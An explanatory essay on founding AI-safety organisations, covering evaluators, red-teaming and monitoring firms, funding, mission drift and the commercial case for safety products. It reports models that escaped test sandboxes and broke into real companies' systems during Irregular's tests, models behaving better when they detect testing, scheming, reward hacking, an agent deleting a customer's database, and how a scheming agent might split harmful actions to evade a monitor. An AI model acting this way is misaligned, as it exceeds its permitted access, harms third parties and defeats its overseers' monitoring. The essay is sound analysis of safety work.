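# Founding organisations to reduce AI risk: the arguments for them, commercial incentives and mission drift

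## What these organisations do and who pays them

Since about 2023, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have founded firms and nonprofits to make it less dangerous. Some of these organisations sell software for testing or supervising AI systems. Others examine new models before release, advise on governance, write standards or publish research. The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026).

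The founders' central worry is loss of control. In describing its mission, METR says that AI systems will probably at some point do most of what humans can do, from running businesses to developing new technologies. Systems more capable than people could then pursue goals that conflict with human interests. This could happen without anyone wanting it. Decision-makers might miss the danger, or see it and fail to coordinate, and events might move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious. Other founders worry first about misuse, such as criminals using a model to break into computer networks. In a 2026 case that had elements of both, OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

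Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have commercial reasons to spend too little on preventing such harm. A company that holds back a model for another month of testing bears the cost of the delay while its competitors go ahead, but much of the damage from a careless release would fall on other people. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that races to market and, where it has to test at all, sets its own rules and judges its own results. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, also expects the race to leave gaps in the companies' own safety research (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that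 matches people across most kinds of work). Hobbhahn runs a business that would fill such gaps, and Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations with an interest in independent evaluation. Frontier AI companies do test their models in-house, and the claim that they do too little rests more on an argument about incentives than on a measured shortfall.

### Four kinds of technical work

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Testers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations test for skill at hacking or biology, others test for conduct such as lying, and others examine the developer's safety procedures rather than the model. A developer that finds strong hacking ability can make the model refuse certain requests, test it again, and postpone the release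 if the fix fails. Alex Mallen, of the research nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave better during the test.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave so that its makers can fix weaknesses before someone hostile finds them. They might write a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a document that the model will later read. The security firm Gray Swan runs an ongoing competition for such attacks, with over 23,000 participants according to the firm's *Research-First AI Security*.

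Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, the web of numerical connections that makes up a modern AI model. Researchers use it to look for the internal cause of a wrong answer, which an ordinary test doesn't reveal. For example, a user of a tool built by the nonprofit lab Transluce asked a Llama model how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", and the model answered zero. The tool showed that the model's active internal units included a cluster related to Indian cities and currency, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed that cluster, the model correctly answered two. This is one user's anecdote about a toy problem, but researchers hope to find and suppress a tendency to deceive in the same way.

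Monitoring means watching a system while people use it and stepping in when something goes wrong. It matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A monitor may check an agent's inputs and outputs and block actions that break the customer's rules.

### Kinds of organisation

Safety tooling firms sell software for testing, monitoring, securing or understanding AI systems. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, has one product that automatically attacks a customer's AI systems and another that blocks dangerous behaviour in live use. Both are trained on attacks from a competition it runs. Link (2026) reports in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that the company has more than 20 customers, including frontier AI companies and large businesses in other fields.

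Evaluation organisations produce findings instead of software. METR spent its early years measuring what AI agents can do on a computer, on a scale from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. Its staff also prototyped a scheme under which developers strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities rise, and METR says many developers have since adopted policies based on it. An evaluator can change what companies do without selling them anything. An evaluation organisation need not have a safety purpose. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, became known for benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that measure whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It added tests of frontier risks in August 2026.

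A governance consultancy works on the client's organisation more than on the model. It advises on matters such as who may approve a release, what evidence a safety claim needs and which records the company keeps. Much of this trade came to AI from other fields. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance consultancy Adelard, worked in nuclear safety before he worked on AI evaluations for the British government. Accenture, a general consulting firm, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic. A founder who starts a consultancy out of concern about AI therefore competes with firms that have long client lists and no particular view on extreme risk.

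Standards and insurance firms try to give businesses a financial reason to be careful. At its launch, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) planned to offer insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). The firm publishes a standard, AIUC-1, for deploying agents safely. Auditors and red-teamers check a customer's agent against the standard, and the terms of insurance depend on what they find. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a profile of the firm, compares the scheme to the security attestations that made large companies willing to buy cloud software. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* identifies the likely applicants as businesses whose agents deal with the public, read confidential data or handle critical work, and which need to reassure buyers or their own boards.

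Nonprofit research groups publish findings and tools for others to use. Transluce builds systems that help people examine AI agents, test their behaviour and interpret their inner workings. According to its fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, developers have used these systems when aligning frontier models such as Claude 4.

These categories overlap. Apollo Research, for example, evaluates models for frontier AI companies, publishes research, works on governance and has begun to build a monitoring product.

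### Legal forms

What separates the legal forms, for the purposes of this subject, is who controls the organisation and who may take its profit.

A nonprofit has no owners and is controlled by a board of directors or trustees. It may earn a surplus, but it must spend that surplus on its stated purpose. In the United States, most such groups seek recognition as charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which makes donations to them tax-deductible. They can still charge for their work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit incorporated in 2022, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies for consulting to avoid subsidising them, offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies, and puts the revenue towards its charitable mission.

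Under fiscal sponsorship, a new project operates within an existing charity instead of forming its own legal entity. The charity receives donations for the project and is legally responsible for it. The project's leaders run the daily work, but the charity's board has final authority, and any surplus stays within the charity. The arrangement suits new projects, and many leave it as they grow. MATS's *Financial Transparency* records that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, operated under a fiscal sponsor until it became an independent charity in 2024.

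Shareholders own an ordinary company and elect its directors. They profit through dividends or by selling their shares for more than they paid. Founders usually begin with most of the shares and give up some control with each round of investment.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company. Shareholders elect the board and may take the profit, but the directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The interpretability firm Goodfire describes itself as a PBC, and Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving fiscal sponsorship to become one. Founders can choose this form for practical reasons as well as principled ones. Luthien, a young AI safety nonprofit, decided to convert because its accelerator (a short programme that trains and backs new companies) accepts only for-profit firms, and because grants arrived more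 slowly than its market changed. PBC status doesn't identify a company as a safety organisation, since OpenAI also became a PBC in October 2025 (see *The OpenAI governance transition*).

### Where the money comes from

Most of the nonprofits rely on grants and donations. The research group Epoch AI relies primarily on donors, according to its *Support us* page. METR's supporters include large foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled funds. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the frontier ones, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a good deal. Even donors who attach no conditions choose whom to support and can stop giving.

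Unlike a customer or donor, a venture capital investor buys a share of a young company and expects to sell it for far more, usually when the company is sold or listed on a stock market. The company uses the money to pay for staff and computing before it earns enough from customers to cover them. Some investors in this field, such as Juniper Ventures, look specifically for companies that make AI safer, while others, such as Sequoia, invest in all kinds of technology.

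Some of the customers are frontier AI companies. Holmes, in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular, a security firm, to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, but said in a company blog post quoted by CNBC that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

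Selling to other businesses gives these organisations a much larger number of potential buyers. A bank that deploys AI agents may pay for a monitor, a certificate or advice on which model to use, even though it has no say over how OpenAI trains a model. Vals AI keeps its main test questions secret, so that developers cannot train on them, and licenses a separate private set to companies for their own checks.

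Governments buy a little of these organisations' work. METR has a small contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks, and Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* names the British government as a partner in testing models' hacking abilities.

The table shows the product, legal form and sources of money of eight organisations in late 2026. Private firms seldom publish full accounts, so the last column names the main known payers without ranking them by amount.

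| Organisation | Main product or service | Legal form | Main payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluations of AI agents, incident investigations | Nonprofit | Foundations and individual donors |
| Transluce | Open tools for examining AI systems | Nonprofit | Donors |
| Apollo Research | Model evaluations, monitoring of coding agents | PBC | Investors, AI companies, some philanthropy |
| Goodfire | Interpretability platform | PBC | Investors, corporate and scientific customers |
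| Irregular | Security tests of frontier models | For-profit company | Investors, frontier AI companies, governments |
| Gray Swan | Red-teaming and monitoring software | For-profit company | Investors, frontier AI companies, other businesses |
| Vals AI | Benchmarks and private test sets | For-profit company | Investors, businesses that buy its tests |
| AIUC | Standard, audits and insurance for AI agents | For-profit company | Investors, businesses that sell or use agents |

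A venture-backed firm can become a public benefit corporation (PBC) without advertising it. "For-profit company" in the table therefore means only that the firm's owners can profit from it, and its charter may also commit it to a public benefit.

### Mission drift

Every source of money in the table comes with preferences. Mission drift is an organisation's gradual shift from its founding purpose towards whatever keeps it funded, preserves its access to models or lets it grow. It usually happens through a series of decisions that each make sense to the people making them. For example, a firm that set out to detect deception in AI models might agree to build a customer a filter that stops chatbots leaking private data. If the filter sells and more customers want features for it, then two years later most of the engineers could be working on the filter while the deception project has one part-time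 researcher. Hobbhahn, who advocates selling safety products, concedes that where a product's incentives diverge from safety "you get pulled sideways". Donors worry about this too. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025) that foundations regularly ask how they can be sure she will not "pull an OpenAI".

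Organisations also change course for good reasons, so a useful definition of drift can't count every change. METR began by measuring what agents can do and later took up the question of whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Agents had become more capable in the meantime, and no AI company was paying METR to change its focus. The test is whether the organisation would have chosen the new activity for the sake of its mission even if it brought in no money. METR's change appears to pass this test, but the imaginary firm's filter fails unless the firm can show that it learns something about catching deception from catching data leaks.

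One objection is that this test is too strict. A reader who replied to *The case for AGI safety products* argued that good founders try several products until one sells, and can return a year later with the money and staff to build what safety requires. On that view, a dull but profitable product serves the mission, even though nobody would build it for the mission alone. The argument has force, but founders who have drifted from the mission will also promise to return to it, and probably believe they will. It is better to judge such a product as fundraising, by how much safety work its profits actually pay for and how soon.

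Applying the test also means guessing what an organisation would have done in a situation it never faced, and founders are poor judges of their own motives. Outsiders can check some of the evidence. A project is more likely to pass if it was in the organisation's plans before any customer asked for it, and a record of turning down well-paid work is better evidence than a mission statement. Nonprofits can fail too, for example when a research group picks its topics to suit a foundation. An evaluator that drops an awkward question to stay on good terms with a developer has also drifted, even if no money changed hands.

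## Whether a new organisation adds safety work or only moves it

An organisation can hold to its purpose and still make little difference, because its staff might have done the same work somewhere else. In 2023, however, Marius Hobbhahn argued that many of the people a new group hires would otherwise do no safety work. He had just founded Apollo Research and called his piece "certainly biased".

### The unused-talent argument

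Hobbhahn accepted that it is normally smarter to join an existing organisation, find a mentor there and build something from within. He thought AI safety was an exception because it was turning away so many good people. He believed the applicants to Apollo's hiring round alone could probably staff a handful of new organisations. He estimated that there were between 2 and 20 times as many people able to contribute as there were places. The low figure covers people who could do useful work within a month, and the high one includes those who would need up to half a year and a good mentor. He admitted he had no solid method for this estimate, and some of his evidence was confidential.

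The usual fallback was independent research on a small grant, which few people with families or established careers would risk. Others would stay in ordinary technology jobs or take up capability work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Hobbhahn concluded that the field loses very little even if a new group fails, since its staff can take the experience they gained to another group.

Existing groups could in principle absorb these people by hiring faster. Magdalena Wache, who replied to Hobbhahn, used to prefer this because an established group already has managers and an operations team, but she changed her mind after talking to people at a few safety organisations. She wrote that large groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and that growth saves less on administration than one would expect. A scandal in one team also damages the reputation of the organisation's other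 teams.

These obstacles to growth also apply to a new group as soon as it succeeds. Another reader pointed out that companies are usually assumed to grow at a rate that doesn't depend on their size. If so, a 200-person organisation growing by 10% a year adds 20 jobs, while a ten-person one adds one. Hobbhahn's answer was that existing groups could expand the field tenfold every four years but probably not every two. He wanted the faster pace because he expected AI to transform the world by 2033 or earlier. Someone who expects this to happen decades later has less reason to accept his conclusion.

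### Who becomes a founder

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, argued in 2025 that the field also lacks people willing to found organisations. In his account, researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than founders do, so ambitious newcomers learn to want research posts. He added that people who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious and sceptical, which doesn't win over investors. Some grantmakers had also deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, partly because they feared that rapid expansion would lower the quality of the field.

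Kidd disclosed his interest as a founder and described much of the piece as opinion without the support he would have liked. His best numbers come from MATS, where applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. Over three years, those rates would produce nearly six times as many fellowship applicants but only twice as many working researchers. The gap is consistent with a shortage of places, although application counts also rise when a field becomes fashionable and the same people apply to many programmes. The numbers are little evidence about status, and many people may choose research simply because they are good at it.

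### Three objections

Hobbhahn's critics doubted that founders are unused talent. One wrote that most people who can found an organisation could also be a middle or senior manager in an existing one, and would probably achieve more there. Hobbhahn replied that it depends on how much managing the existing group would let them do and on whether anyone there wants to pursue their idea. A researcher whose approach no existing group shares has nowhere to manage work on it. Other readers mentioned people who live far from any safety organisation and can't move. But the objection seems right for a founder in London or San Francisco with a conventional plan.

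Raising money was another difficulty. Ajeya Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. She welcomed the call for new groups but warned that its readers might not find it easy to get money from her. Seed grants to young, inexperienced founders had often led to complications, so Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for helping someone start an organisation than for helping the same person change careers. Hobbhahn had instead hoped for a standard starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year. With one person reading the applications, each new proposal also competed with existing groups for her attention as well as for the budget.

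The remaining dispute was over whether the field lacked good research agendas rather than organisations. Hobbhahn thought a team could begin without an agenda, by replicating other people's results or taking on projects that established groups wanted to hand over, and develop its own ideas after a year or so. A critic of an early proposal for an incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) answered that this leaves out the most valuable option, spending the time understanding the problem and looking for a new approach. A team with six months of funding can't risk that, because the organisation will close if the exploration fails, so it picks something that funders already recognise and other groups are probably doing too. The critic suggested guaranteeing at least two years of funding. He thought organisations seldom change direction later, which makes starting with a copied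 project a more serious problem than Hobbhahn allowed.

### Working out the counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of an organisation is the difference it makes compared with what its people, money and customers would have done without it. As a sum:

counterfactual effect = useful work added − work displaced − harm done

The displaced work is the safety work that the same people and money would have produced elsewhere. The harm done includes only damage that would not have happened without the new organisation.

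In an example with invented numbers, a new organisation has ten staff. Without it, four would have worked at other safety groups, four in unrelated jobs and two on capability work. One unit is a year of useful work by a researcher at an established safety group. Staff at the new organisation produce only 0.6 units each a year, because they are inexperienced and spend time on fundraising and payroll, so together they produce 6 units. The organisation displaces 4 units, because four of its staff would have produced a full unit each at other safety groups. If it also does 1 unit of harm, its net effect is 6 − 4 − 1 = +1 unit a year.

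Keeping the two people out of capability work does not count as a benefit here, because a large AI company can usually replace two engineers, so losing them hardly slows it.

| Change to the example | Added | Displaced | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| Six of the ten would have worked at safety groups | 6 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Staff produce 0.4 units each | 4 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
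| The grant would have paid for three more researchers elsewhere | 6 | 7 | 1 | −2 |
| A serious accident raises the harm | 6 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Safety groups refill the four posts with people 80% as productive | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | +4.2 |

Small changes in the assumptions can switch the result between a net gain and a net loss, and a founder could easily get most of them wrong by that much. The last row matters most. If the groups that lost staff can refill their posts from a long queue of good applicants, they lose only 0.2 units per person. The organisation then produces a net gain even if all ten of its staff came from other safety groups (6 − 2 − 1 = +3). Hobbhahn's argument therefore depends mostly on his claim about surplus talent.

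How much safety work a new organisation adds depends partly on how easily existing groups can replace the people who leave to join it. A group that loses a junior engineer may have fifty applicants, but few people can lead a research team, and those who can are the most likely to leave and found an organisation. In estimating what the new organisation adds, a founder should therefore subtract nearly all the work they would have done in their old job, but much less of the work their junior hires would have done.

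### Harm during tests run with Irregular

Safety groups can do damage. Hobbhahn conceded that they may accidentally speed up AI development, for instance by building capable agents to test them. Another of his readers worried that each new independent group adds a place from which dangerous information can leak. The harm was more direct in 2026, when models that the security firm Irregular was testing broke into the systems of real companies.

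According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers built a simulation in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. They invented a name for the company without noticing that a little-known real website used it. The test environment was also connected to the internet by mistake. In the great majority of runs, the models attacked the simulated company, whose internal addresses they had received with their instructions, but in a handful they targeted the real one.

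Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, then unreleased, exploited a vulnerability in early July, read information and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. It guessed a password at one company, which shared the fictional target's name, and used login details from public repositories at the other two, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google says the model stopped in all three cases and did no damage.

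The companies assigned blame differently. A Meta spokesperson blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Google pointed to a bug in the test environment. Anthropic, whose models had also reached real companies, described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It listed checks that either side could have made and promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

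In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, admitted one configuration error. In one Anthropic case, a model published malicious code that outside companies then ran. Lahav's co-founder, Omer Nevo, attributed this partly to instructions that Anthropic had given the model and that Irregular couldn't see. Lahav later mentioned time pressure too, as Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

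On the evidence available, the open connection was mainly Irregular's failure, though its customers also failed to check it. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, treats this as a problem of supplier management rather than four companies each losing control of a model. On that view, founding specialist evaluators also carries a risk, because when several developers share one supplier, a single mistake reaches all of them.

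Not all of this damage should count against Irregular. Without the firm, the developers would have hired someone else or run the tests themselves, and they make mistakes too. The break-in at Hugging Face is probably an example of a developer's own mistake. The Irish Times counts it among Irregular's cases, but Lahav denies any involvement, and The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that OpenAI's agent reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, not an open connection.

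The misconfiguration isn't evidence of mission drift either. Irregular's founders set out to learn how dangerous models behave, and they were doing that when the tests went wrong. A charity with no customers could have made the same error. It would be evidence of drift if the firm had knowingly dropped safety checks to meet its customers' release dates. Lahav's remark about time pressure raises that possibility but doesn't show that it happened.

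Irregular's conduct afterwards is more relevant to drift. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that the firm would not say whether the flaw had affected other clients. Yet Irregular later said, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. It therefore already knew about Google, which did not publicly admit the incident until September. Irregular's August account did not give the total number of incidents, and the computer scientist Alan Woodward told the news site The Record that it contained "a lot of marketing spin". Contractors normally keep their clients' secrets, and Irregular says that it told the people affected. Still, a firm whose purpose is to reveal what models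 can do kept quiet about an incident involving one, which suited a customer. Nevo says that Irregular lost no clients over the affair and that its relations with them grew stronger.

### Incubators

Incubators try to produce more founders, and they differ in whom they choose and how they fund them. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit, selects individuals who want to start a safety organisation, helps them find co-founders and introduces the resulting teams to donors and investors. Entrepreneur First, an investment firm, also recruits people before they have a company. Its def/acc programme (short for "defensive acceleration") looks for founders to build technologies that protect against threats, including those from AI, and the firm takes shares in the companies it backs. 5050, run by the venture capital firm Fifty Years, teaches scientists and engineers how to turn research into a company. Seldon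 Lab works with young companies that build security and safety technology for advanced AI.

How a programme makes its money influences which ideas it accepts. One that earns its return from shares needs companies that can grow and sell, so it is unlikely to accept a group that plans to publish its findings and charge nobody. Luthien, as described earlier, changed its legal form to satisfy its accelerator.

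There is little data on outcomes. Catalyze announced 11 new organisations from its London programme of winter 2024–25, which suggests that an incubator can get several groups started. The announcement doesn't show how many of the founders would have started something anyway, or what they gave up to do it. A useful test would compare the later work of applicants whom a programme narrowly rejected with that of the people it accepted. No incubator in this field appears to have published such a comparison.

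The critic who wanted two years of guaranteed funding also warned that incubators won't necessarily produce the good safety organisations he agreed would make the world better. The easiest groups to create are those doing work that is already popular. A mediocre group founded quickly may also tie up the people who would have built an excellent one more slowly. An incubator that reports only how many groups it has launched will tend to make both mistakes.

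### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Hobbhahn guessed in 2023 that the main donors together gave AI safety high tens of millions of dollars a year. Grantmakers were short of staff. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller donor, expected to prioritise independent researchers and its existing grantees over most new organisations, even if it doubled its fundraising.

Open Philanthropy later hired more people. Peter Favaloro, who set up its new team for technical grants, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending for too long. He was also surprised that, when the funder looked for opportunities it was missing, it found few excellent projects that were ready for funding. This is some evidence against the view that many capable people lacked only money, though it fits Kidd's complaint that the field trains researchers and neglects founders.

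Venture capital made a bigger difference. Irregular, founded in 2023, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. That one round was about as large as Hobbhahn's estimate of a year's giving to the field. Kidd listed half a dozen other AI security startups that had launched with venture money in 2025. But capital on this scale doesn't create jobs in proportion, since Irregular had only about 50 employees a year later.

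How much safety work a new organisation adds depends as much on where its money comes from as on how much it raises. A grant to a new group may come out of another group's budget, but Irregular's investors would probably not have given their $80 million to a safety charity. A founder who raises venture capital can therefore displace less safety work than one who competes for grants, as long as the company keeps doing safety work once its investors expect a return.

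## Why some founders sell safety products instead of seeking grants

In the long run, a company does what its customers will pay for. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that customers in some fields will pay for work that also makes future AI safer. He published it in January 2026 alongside the news that Apollo Research was becoming a public benefit corporation, so he was defending a decision he had just made. But he says he isn't fully confident in the argument, and he discusses its weak points at length.

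He uses "AGI safety product" to mean a product that makes a profit and meaningfully reduces risk from future, much more capable AI. He has in mind systems that could run research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He finds the argument less clear for systems far more intelligent than people.

### Hobbhahn's argument

Businesses now run into some of the problems that safety researchers used to predict. Since late 2024, researchers have seen what Hobbhahn calls "baby versions" of these problems, such as models that secretly pursue a goal of their own (scheming) or exploit loopholes in how they are scored (reward hacking). Users run into them too, as when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database. A business that fears such a loss has a reason to buy protection, and the firm that sells it sees far more real failures than a research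 group could. Hobbhahn compares this shift to solar power, which suited universities when it needed scientific advances and companies once it needed factories and sales.

Hobbhahn also expects demand to grow. If AI takes over a rising share of the economy's work, the people overseeing it will need tools to keep it safe and secure. He thinks the market for these tools could be huge, because IT security is about 5 to 10% of the size of the IT market. He acknowledges that it could be much smaller if making AI safe turns out to be easy, or much larger if safety becomes the main thing holding AI back. Since companies and governments have led almost every field, he wants people who care about extreme risks to run the companies that lead this one.

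Safety work may also need much more money. Hobbhahn expects AI systems to design tests, run them, analyse the results and improve the next round, so a bigger computing budget would buy more safety work. He wrote that these systems still needed too much human help, but an organisation might be able to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records one grant of $2,178,700. Hobbhahn wants donors to fund automated safety work too, but guesses that venture investors usually move faster.

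Hobbhahn argues that founders with no interest in extreme risks would build these companies too late, even if safety is going to be profitable. He thinks the market would take years to appear unless someone creates it, and most of the people who understand the risks best already work at nonprofits or frontier AI companies. A firm that only reacts to its customers' complaints would also be useless against a harm so severe that it must not happen even once.

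The claim about lateness is the weakest of these. In 2023 Eric Ho, an entrepreneur who later co-founded Goodfire, noted that several startups with roughly $50 million to $100 million each were already adapting their monitoring software to language models. Established software-monitoring companies such as Datadog were well placed to compete with them. Ordinary monitoring therefore didn't depend on founders who worry about catastrophe. Those founders also can't count on customers to pay for protection against harms that nobody has suffered yet. They must fund that work from profits or donations, and Apollo Research still uses philanthropy for part of its research and its governance work. A mission-driven founder mainly adds a willingness to use the firm's data, skills and profits on problems its customers don't have.

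### Transfer

The case for selling safety products depends on how far solving the safety problems customers pay for today also helps with the extreme risks of later systems. It may not help, either because AI changes or because the customers' problems had little to do with those risks in the first place.

Hobbhahn expects the first systems that can automate AI research to be larger and better-trained versions of current ones. He predicts breakthroughs in memory and in learning on the job, but not a new basic design. If he is right, a team that has spent three years building evaluation tools can adapt them to the new systems much faster than a new team could build them from scratch, an advantage he calls "transfer in time."

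Even if future systems resemble today's, a customer may want help with a problem unrelated to extreme risk. A bank wants its chatbot not to reveal account details, whereas a safety researcher wants to know whether a model inside a frontier AI company is scheming against its developers. Hobbhahn concedes that many such problems don't overlap, but he thinks work on one can help with the other in two situations. Sometimes both need the same method, such as a good way to read a model's internal workings. In other cases one solution covers both, as when limits on who can open a file keep out a dishonest employee today and a misaligned AI later.

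Hobbhahn's most obvious candidate is monitoring AI agents. Suppose a software company lets an agent edit its code. A monitor checks each command before it runs, estimates how likely it is to cause harm, and blocks it or alerts a person if the risk is too high. The customer complains when the monitor lets through a command that wrongly deletes a file or interrupts harmless work, and the firm selling the monitor uses those complaints to make its estimates more accurate. Hobbhahn argues that a firm with a well-calibrated monitor can easily adapt it to other kinds of failure. He adds that even if people can no longer read a future model's reasoning, the commands it sends to other software will probably remain readable for longer.

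Years of customer data could make a monitor excellent at catching agents' mistakes but barely better at catching deliberate deception. An agent that deletes a database by mistake doesn't try to hide it, but a scheming agent might split a harmful action into innocent-looking pieces or learn what the monitor ignores. Apollo has tried to reduce this problem by starting with companies at the frontier of building or using agents, whose problems are more likely to resemble those of later systems.

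Hobbhahn thinks the commercial route fails for agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. No business has an obvious use for the results, so a company in the field would soon have to switch to something it could sell. He therefore thinks theoretical groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should stay nonprofit. He also thinks most governance work belongs in nonprofits, although he sees room for consultancies.

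Hobbhahn calls the transfer assumption "load-bearing" because the rest of the argument depends on it. A large market and fast-moving investors only make the firm bigger, and the extra staff are a distraction if nobody learns anything about dangerous AI from its product. Hobbhahn accepts that anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on progress in theory should reject his conclusion. He also admits that the transfer he expects from monitoring hasn't yet been confirmed in practice.

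### More reliable AI is also more profitable

Another worry, raised by a reader who was considering building safety monitors, is that businesses might respond to a good monitor by using more AI. That would make the models more profitable and encourage developers to build stronger ones. He suggested asking whether a company that cared about safety only as far as it made money would have its capabilities team build the same product. If so, the product may be an ordinary improvement to AI that is labelled as safety.

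Hobbhahn agreed that monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful. He thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, since hundreds of people already work on that full-time, and he saw little harm in ordinary programmers becoming faster. The reader replied that he had left out the effect on AI developers' profits. That seems right, although one small firm must add very little to those profits.

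AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued in 2024 that safety startups would speed up capabilities only negligibly, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. One co-author estimated that holding back for fear of helping capabilities slows AI progress by at most 5% while probably halving progress on safety. He gave no calculation and said such effects were hard to estimate. If the numbers are even roughly right, most founders worry too much about this. But the argument covers only the harm a product does, and a firm whose work transfers poorly still achieves little.

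### Other arguments for companies

Ho's 2023 list of business ideas is more concrete than most later arguments, and he acknowledges more openly how ordinary the work would be. Several of his ideas appear below, with his reservation about each.

| Business | What the customer buys | Ho's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attacks on its models by people and programs | Frontier AI companies are few, though each may pay a lot |
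| Evaluation and auditing | Tests for dangerous abilities, checks on security and compliance | Nonprofits do it for free, and governments may do it too |
| Monitoring | Software that records a model's outputs and flags failures | Most of the failures would be mundane |
| Restricted agents | A framework that allows an agent only certain actions | OpenAI could offer a competing framework |
| Interpretability software | Explanations of why a model behaves as it does | The research was at an early stage |
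| Automation with safety research | An AI that does a job such as screening recruits by phone | Few businesses truly need safety research to succeed |

Ho expected many of these companies to start with short-term problems and be well placed to take on long-term risks later, which is an earlier form of Hobbhahn's transfer assumption. The last row shows how broadly this assumption can be applied, since a company that automates phone interviews counts as a safety company only if its product can't work without new safety research.

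AE Studio argues that alignment as a whole is too large for anyone to know whether they are making progress, so founders should pick a smaller problem and let customers judge the result. It also responds to the fear that a method that works on today's models will fail on stronger ones. It argues that a startup could probably detect the failure, and that the evidence would persuade people better than theory does. It adds that repeated improvement might make the method work on stronger models. Both replies assume that the method fails visibly while models are still weak enough to study safely, but a method for catching deception may not fail that way.

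BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety and a short incubator programme, argues most strongly that sales test usefulness better than grants do. A research group can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers that its work matters, but a company runs out of money if nobody wants its product. BlueDot adds that companies can work in places where frontier AI companies have little control. A request to an AI system may pass through several companies' software, and each company could add a safeguard, just as each business that handles a card payment between the shop and the bank can check for fraud.

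A sale is good evidence that a product solves a problem the buyer has noticed, such as an agent that keeps breaking the company's code. The sale of a monitor could therefore be strong evidence of its everyday accuracy but almost no evidence that it works against scheming, which the buyer may never have seen.

### The case for trying a nonprofit first

Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, thinks founders should try a nonprofit first because customers distort an organisation's direction far more than donors do. Donors may be wrong about what reduces risk, but they usually want to reduce it, so trying to please them keeps a founder's work close to that aim. Customers mostly want immediate improvements to their own lives. Woods accepts that a company can raise much more money, but she thinks money only helps an organisation move faster, which is no use if it is heading in the wrong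 direction. She thinks direction matters especially in this field because people so easily believe they are helping when they are making things worse.

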